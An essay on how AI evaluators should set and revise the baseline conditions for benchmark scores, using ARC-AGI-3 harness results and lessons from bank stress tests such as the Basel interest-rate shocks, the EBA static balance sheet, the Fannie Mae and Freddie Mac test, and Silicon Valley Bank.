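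ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so these results don't show how much scores vary between runs. We can't tell whether Astra really does worse with low effort than with none. ARC Prize's testing policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every Astra result in the table cost more than $17,000. A published baseline is useful to readers only if the evaluator records such exceptions.

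Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that The Next Web's own launch coverage made the same mistake. By the formula above, the difference between the models under the Standard harness accounts for 54.9 of the 92.1 points, and the change of harness and effort accounts for the other 37.2. The improvement is very large either way, but the popular comparison overstates it by about two thirds.

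### Whose setup should be the baseline?

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn, with only brief notes and a partial record of its moves.

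When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI changed both settings at once and gives no score for either alone, so we don't know how much each contributed. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, use them.

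That is an argument for using the expected deployment as the baseline. This baseline suits a buyer who wants to know how a product will perform, but one model can have many deployments. OpenAI advises outside programmers to move from its older interface to the one it used in this experiment, so their products may not match ChatGPT. Before release, the developer also knows more than anyone else about how people will use the model, and has a stake in which deployment is chosen as the baseline.

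A baseline built from the developer's best setup is better for testing claims that a model can't do something, since a weak harness can hide an ability. But others may have a better setup than the developer's. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness Nvidia built.

A custom setup can also contain knowledge about the test that the model lacks. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The official leaderboard excluded such harnesses at the time, because ARC Prize wanted to measure the model rather than the people who built software for it.

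Developers can also choose their best setup after seeing the scores. The Next Web describes a draft of OpenAI's launch post that gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live post gave 99.99%. The draft figure matches the Provider Adapter result at maximum effort, and the later one is close to the result at high effort, the best of the six. Fortune found that OpenAI had altered five other figures after publication, not all in Astra's favour. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the term "benchmaxxing" for repeated testing under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that configurations and grading often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain each revision. Explanations would help even if nobody acted in bad faith, because readers can't otherwise tell an honest correction from a favourable choice.

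A common setup, such as the Standard harness, limits this freedom and lets people compare companies, but it doesn't affect all models equally. A harness that discards private reasoning hurts a model trained to rely on that reasoning more than it hurts one trained to keep good notes. ARC Prize defends this condition by arguing that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. That is a reasonable test of general intelligence, but a company choosing software for its accounts department has no reason to accept this restriction.

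The common setup is the best one to freeze for public comparisons, because it is the only candidate that stays the same across developers. A report should add the expected deployment as a second baseline with its own shocks, since the effort results show that shocks don't transfer between baselines. For a claim about what a model can't do, the second baseline should be the strongest setup anyone has found. ARC Prize has decided to publish both of its harness results from now on, clearly labelled.

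### Six interest-rate shocks

Banks have used common shocks for much longer than AI evaluators have. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, requires banks to test how changes in interest rates would affect them. Its *Recalibration of shocks in the interest rate risk in the banking book* refers to "six prescribed" shocks. In two of them, all interest rates rise or fall together. In another two, mainly short-term rates rise or fall. In the last two, short-term and long-term rates move in opposite directions, which makes the yield curve (interest rates plotted against loan length) steeper or flatter.

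The size of each shock depends on the currency. The Reserve Bank of India follows the same scheme, and its *Governance, measurement and management of Interest Rate Risk in Banking Book* (2023) builds all six shocks from a parallel, a short and a long component. The steeper and flatter curves each combine two of these components, so even this short, fixed list includes shocks that change more than one parameter.

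The standard, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes, also uses two baselines because it measures two things. For economic value, which is what a bank's existing assets are worth minus what it owes, banks assume a run-off balance sheet, where existing loans and deposits mature and the bank doesn't replace them. For interest income over the next year, banks assume a constant balance sheet, where they replace whatever matures.

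A hypothetical bank shows why both are necessary. It owns a ten-year bond worth $100 that pays 3% a year, funded by $90 of overnight deposits at 1% and $10 of its own capital. Its yearly net interest income is $3.00 − $0.90 = $2.10. Then all rates rise by two percentage points. The deposits now cost $2.70 a year, so income falls to $0.30, but the bank still makes a profit. However, the bond is now worth only $84.56 to a buyer who can get 5% elsewhere, and the loss of $15.44 is more than the bank's capital.

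The bank looks profitable by one measure and insolvent by the other. A run-off balance sheet can't be used to measure income, because the deposits, and what the bank pays for them, would disappear overnight. A supervisor therefore has good reason to freeze two conventions and label each one, much as ARC Prize has done with its harnesses.

Even standard interest-rate shocks become outdated. The Basel Committee first set its six shocks in April 2016, according to banking.vision, and revised their sizes in July 2024. Investment Executive's *Basel Committee tweaks rate shock rules* explains that the old method had trouble with periods when rates were close to zero. The revised standard, published by BIS, took effect in January 2026, almost ten years after the shocks were first set. By contrast, the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% at its launch in March 2026 to 99.9% in September,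 so a similar list for AI tests would need to be revised much more often.

### A balance sheet that can't change

The European Banking Authority (EBA) freezes its baseline more strictly. The EBA's *2025 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2024) applied one ordinary and one adverse economic scenario to banks that hold about 75% of the sector's assets. Every bank started from its accounts at the end of 2024 and projected them to the end of 2027, using its own models within tight limits.

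The bank had to assume a static balance sheet. It replaced every loan that matured with a similar one of the same currency, credit quality and original maturity. It also kept the same mix of business and could not raise new capital. The EBA allowed no exemptions, even for banks carrying out mandatory restructuring plans. If a bank had agreed to sell a subsidiary in December but completed the sale in January, it had to keep the subsidiary on the balance sheet.

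The assumption is unrealistic, since any bank would react to three years of recession. But it stops a bank from improving its result by promising to sell bad loans or cut lending, which supervisors would find hard to check. It also makes banks' results comparable. However, it makes the test describe fast-growing or fast-shrinking banks badly. The EBA lets supervisors leave out some banks whose business models don't suit the method.

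The EBA has two ways to account for changes while keeping the baseline fixed. Banks reported completed capital measures and large losses from the first three months of 2025 on a separate template. The EBA publishes these "below the line", but they do not alter the result. Because new capital rules took effect on 1 January 2025, banks also gave their end-2024 figures under the old rules and restated them under the new ones. If a developer fixes a model between testing and release, an AI evaluator could similarly keep the tested version's score and report the fix beside it.

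The EBA's draft for the next exercise, *2027 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2026), still includes a static balance sheet assumption. So the EBA revises the starting date and scenario every time but keeps this assumption.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The strongest evidence against freezing comes from the US stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee home mortgages. In 2002, their supervisor, OFHEO, began using a ten-year stress test to set their capital requirements. Both companies held well over the required capital in all 24 quarters the test was in force. In September 2008, the government declared them insolvent and took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

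Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times as high as the model predicted.

The researchers then re-estimated the same model every quarter, using only the latest seven years of data. This roughly halved the forecast errors after 2006. In the original data, a borrower with a loan worth over 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one with a loan below 60%. By the end of 2008, the updated estimate had risen to 16 times.

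They also calculated expected losses under OFHEO's own scenario, as a share of the loans. The companies had to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of their guarantees.

| Version of the default model | Losses first exceed 0.45% | Estimated losses at the government takeover |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's, never updated | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Same model, updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
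| Updated, with extra variables such as local unemployment | Near the end of 2007 | 3.70% |

Updating the model would have given about three more quarters of warning. The researchers chose the extra variables knowing how the crisis turned out, so the last row may show better results than a supervisor could have achieved at the time. The row for simple updating is less affected by hindsight because it keeps OFHEO's variables.

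OFHEO's scenario had a separate weakness. It copied house prices in four southern states from 1984 to 1993, which fell 11% from peak to trough, while national prices fell almost 18% in the crisis. Prices in the scenario also rose slightly for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are at growing risk of default. Frame and colleagues criticise this early rise, but they don't blame OFHEO for failing to foresee the worst fall on record. With actual prices from the crisis and the most detailed model, losses would have passed the minimum in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

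Even that version would have shown no problem in 2005. The test covered only loans the companies already held, and over half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. OFHEO had considered including future business, but government auditors advised against it in 2002 because any assumption would be speculative. A list of shocks for an AI model has a similar gap if it leaves out tools and scaffolds that people add after release.

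OFHEO had reasons not to change the model. The law required it to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to run it, so it printed every equation and parameter. Changing any of them required a formal public process, and OFHEO faced two companies with great influence in Congress. Publishing everything made the test reproducible, but it also slowed revision and showed the companies which risks the test would miss. Anyone who publishes an AI baseline in full should therefore agree at the same time on how to revise it.

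### What stress testing did not cover at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after it had put much of its money into long-term securities and interest rates had risen. The bank had not yet faced a supervisory stress test, so a frozen baseline didn't cause the failure. The Federal Reserve explains in its review that the first test would have taken place in 2024. Under the rules before the changes of 2018 and 2019, the bank would have been tested every year from 2020. After 2018, it also no longer had to run its own yearly capital stress tests.

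SVB did have to run internal liquidity tests, which checked whether it could meet withdrawals, and it failed them. regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's finding that the bank changed its assumptions to reduce the measured risks instead of addressing the risks themselves. This is the best argument in the evidence from banks for a baseline that the tested organisation can't alter.

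The choice between two official versions of the liquidity coverage ratio would also have determined whether Silicon Valley Bank passed. The ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress, and has to be at least 100%. In February 2023, the bank would have scored 102.5% under a lighter version for banks of its size, which hadn't yet taken effect, and 82.6% under the full version. The Federal Reserve adds that the bank might have managed its cash differently if either version had applied.

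Neither version assumed that depositors would withdraw $42 billion in a single day, as Fortune (2023) reports they did. The bank was also exposed to both rising interest rates and a slowdown in the technology sector, where many of its customers worked, and the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* blames this "specific combination". A list of separate shocks could have included both and still missed how they reinforced each other.

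A timely supervisory test might not have saved the bank. Supervisors would have needed a scenario with rising interest rates, and a capital test doesn't directly measure how quickly depositors leave. In its 2024 tests, the Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios alongside its main one to cover a wider range of conditions.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Bank tests have a common unit, capital. A bank can add a €2 billion loss on loans to a €1 billion loss on bonds and compare the total with its capital, because the same capital absorbs both losses, whichever shock caused them.

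AI evaluations have no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio, which summarises losses in one number. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and network-intrusion tasks are both percentages, but adding a six-point change in one to a six-point change in the other produces a meaningless number. Good results on one test also can't make up for a dangerous result on another. Readers can therefore use a fixed list to see which assumptions change each result, but they can't combine the results into one overall measure of safety.

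The shocks also differ in kind. A recession may happen to a bank, while the evaluator chooses whether to use a different judge. The closest equivalents to an AI baseline in bank testing are conventions such as the static balance sheet and OFHEO's default model. The bank record is useful for deciding how to freeze and revise such conventions, but much less so for deciding how large a shock to a prompt or token budget should be.

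Bank supervisors also eventually learn whether borrowers defaulted. Many claims about AI systems, such as that a model could help with a rare attack, may never be settled as clearly.

### Training against a published list

Developers who know the list can prepare for it. Sometimes this improves the model, because one that learns to handle many prompt wordings is more useful to people who write prompts. It is a problem when the model learns to handle only the wordings on the list.

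Developers can prepare for some rows more easily than others. They can train a model on the listed prompt formats, or on answers that the listed judge tends to score highly. They can do little to prepare for an unchanged rerun except make the model more consistent, which readers would welcome.

An evaluator can detect narrow preparation by withholding some shocks and comparing their effects with those of the published ones. Suppose that, before publication, the wordings on the list lower scores by eight points on average and unlisted wordings of the same kind lower them by nine. A year later, the figures are two and eight. The drop has shrunk by six points for the listed wordings but by only one for the others, so most of the apparent gain in robustness is limited to the list. The evaluator needs the earlier figures because the two sets of wordings may not have been equally hard to begin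 with.

ARC Prize uses this method with tasks rather than shocks. It publishes some tasks, keeps a semi-private set for testing commercial models, and lets only a few trusted people see a fully private set. Testing a commercial model means sending the semi-private tasks to the company that runs it. ARC Prize requires those companies to keep no data, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that some risk of leakage remains. ARC Prize therefore releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores.

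That gap can be hard to interpret. ARC Prize considers the public ARC-AGI-3 games harder than the semi-private ones, so it expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official result. The model may have been better prepared for the public games, but the figures may come from separate runs, and the difference is well within the 15 points that ARC Prize accepts when it checks outside submissions. A model with a score near 10% would hardly ever exceed that tolerance. When both scores approach 100%, the gap has to disappear whether or not anything leaked.

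Withholding shocks also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are fair. Rotating them avoids permanent secrecy but makes one year's report harder to compare with the next. A compromise is to publish the full list of possible shocks and draw a few at random after the developer submits the model. For example, the list might contain 20 prompt wordings, of which the evaluator might use three. If scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of four points, the average over three would have a standard error of about two points. Readers would lose some precision, but a developer would have to prepare for all 20. The evaluator could still run a small fixed set every time for comparison.

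### A rule for changing the baseline

Never changing a baseline is dangerous, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's test shows, but so is changing it freely, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its assumptions. The rule below is a proposal based on these cases and the AI evidence, and no institution has adopted it.

1. The organisation that maintains the list reviews the baseline on a fixed date each year. Between reviews, it changes the baseline only to correct an error, or when scores are so close to 0% or 100% that shocks hardly register.
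2. It announces the new baseline before it sees any new model's results under it. The developers whose models it tests can comment but not decide.
3. Evaluators run the new model and several older ones under both baselines, with the same tasks and the same shocks wherever possible.
4. They publish both sets of results side by side for at least a year, and explain what changed.

The overlap has to cover several models, not only the newest, because score changes vary too much for anyone to convert old scores by adding a constant. Changing the harness added 35.9 points to Astra's score at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort, while a similar change added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games. METR's new task suite in January raised one model's estimate and lowered another's.

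If the change corrects an error, evaluators should also recalculate old results from stored runs. They should keep the original figures visible, since people may have made decisions based on them.

Running two baselines costs more, but not necessarily twice as much. Astra's two maximum-effort runs cost about $43,000 together, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness alone. Running all six effort levels under both harnesses cost nearly $360,000. A sensible overlap would therefore cover a few shocks rather than the entire grid.

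Parallel runs can also show that a baseline is becoming outdated. Frame and colleagues' updated model predicted ten-year default rates one to three percentage points higher than OFHEO's did until 2006, and about six points higher by the end of 2008. Publishing both forecasts every quarter would have shown the gap widening. In AI tests, a growing gap between results from the frozen setup and from current practice would be a reason to bring the next review forward.

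### Checking old reports against later results

Researchers could test whether freezing helps by checking if the values others measured later fell within the range reported at release. They would take the lowest and highest results in each report, including those under its shocks, and test the same version of the model a year later under the conditions relevant to the original claim. Those conditions would be the settings customers had come to use if the claim was about deployment, or the strongest setup anyone had found if the claim was that the model can't do something.

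The Astra results show how a report could fail this check. If an evaluator had frozen the Standard harness and included only shocks to reasoning effort, the report's six results would have ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Every score with the Provider Adapter harness was above 96%, so the report would have missed the value that matters to many users. Both sets of results came out on the same day, so this isn't a test of ageing.

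A report could pass too easily by giving a range from 0% to 100%, so the check should also penalise width. One simple score is

penalty = width of the range + k × distance between the later value and the range

The distance is zero if the later value falls inside the range, and the researchers choose the weight k beforehand. Suppose k = 5 and the later value is 70%. A report that gave a range of 40 to 60% would have a penalty of 70, and one that gave 20 to 80% would have a penalty of 60. If the later value were 55% instead, the narrower range would have a penalty of 20 and the wider one would still have 60.

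Researchers would need many reports to tell whether freezing the baseline helps. If the ranges in 16 out of 20 reports contained the later value, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from about 56% to 94%. Researchers would need around 80 independent reports of each kind to have a good chance of distinguishing an 80% success rate for revised baselines from a 60% rate for frozen ones. Reports on related models aren't independent, so the real number would be higher.

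They could manage with fewer by applying both conventions to the same models, as Frame and colleagues did with the same mortgages. This requires developers to keep old versions available and evaluators to store their prompts, scaffolds and runs. If the ranges from revised baselines contained later values more often without being much wider, yearly revisions would be worth the effort. If frozen baselines did just as well, evaluators could keep the simpler comparison for longer.
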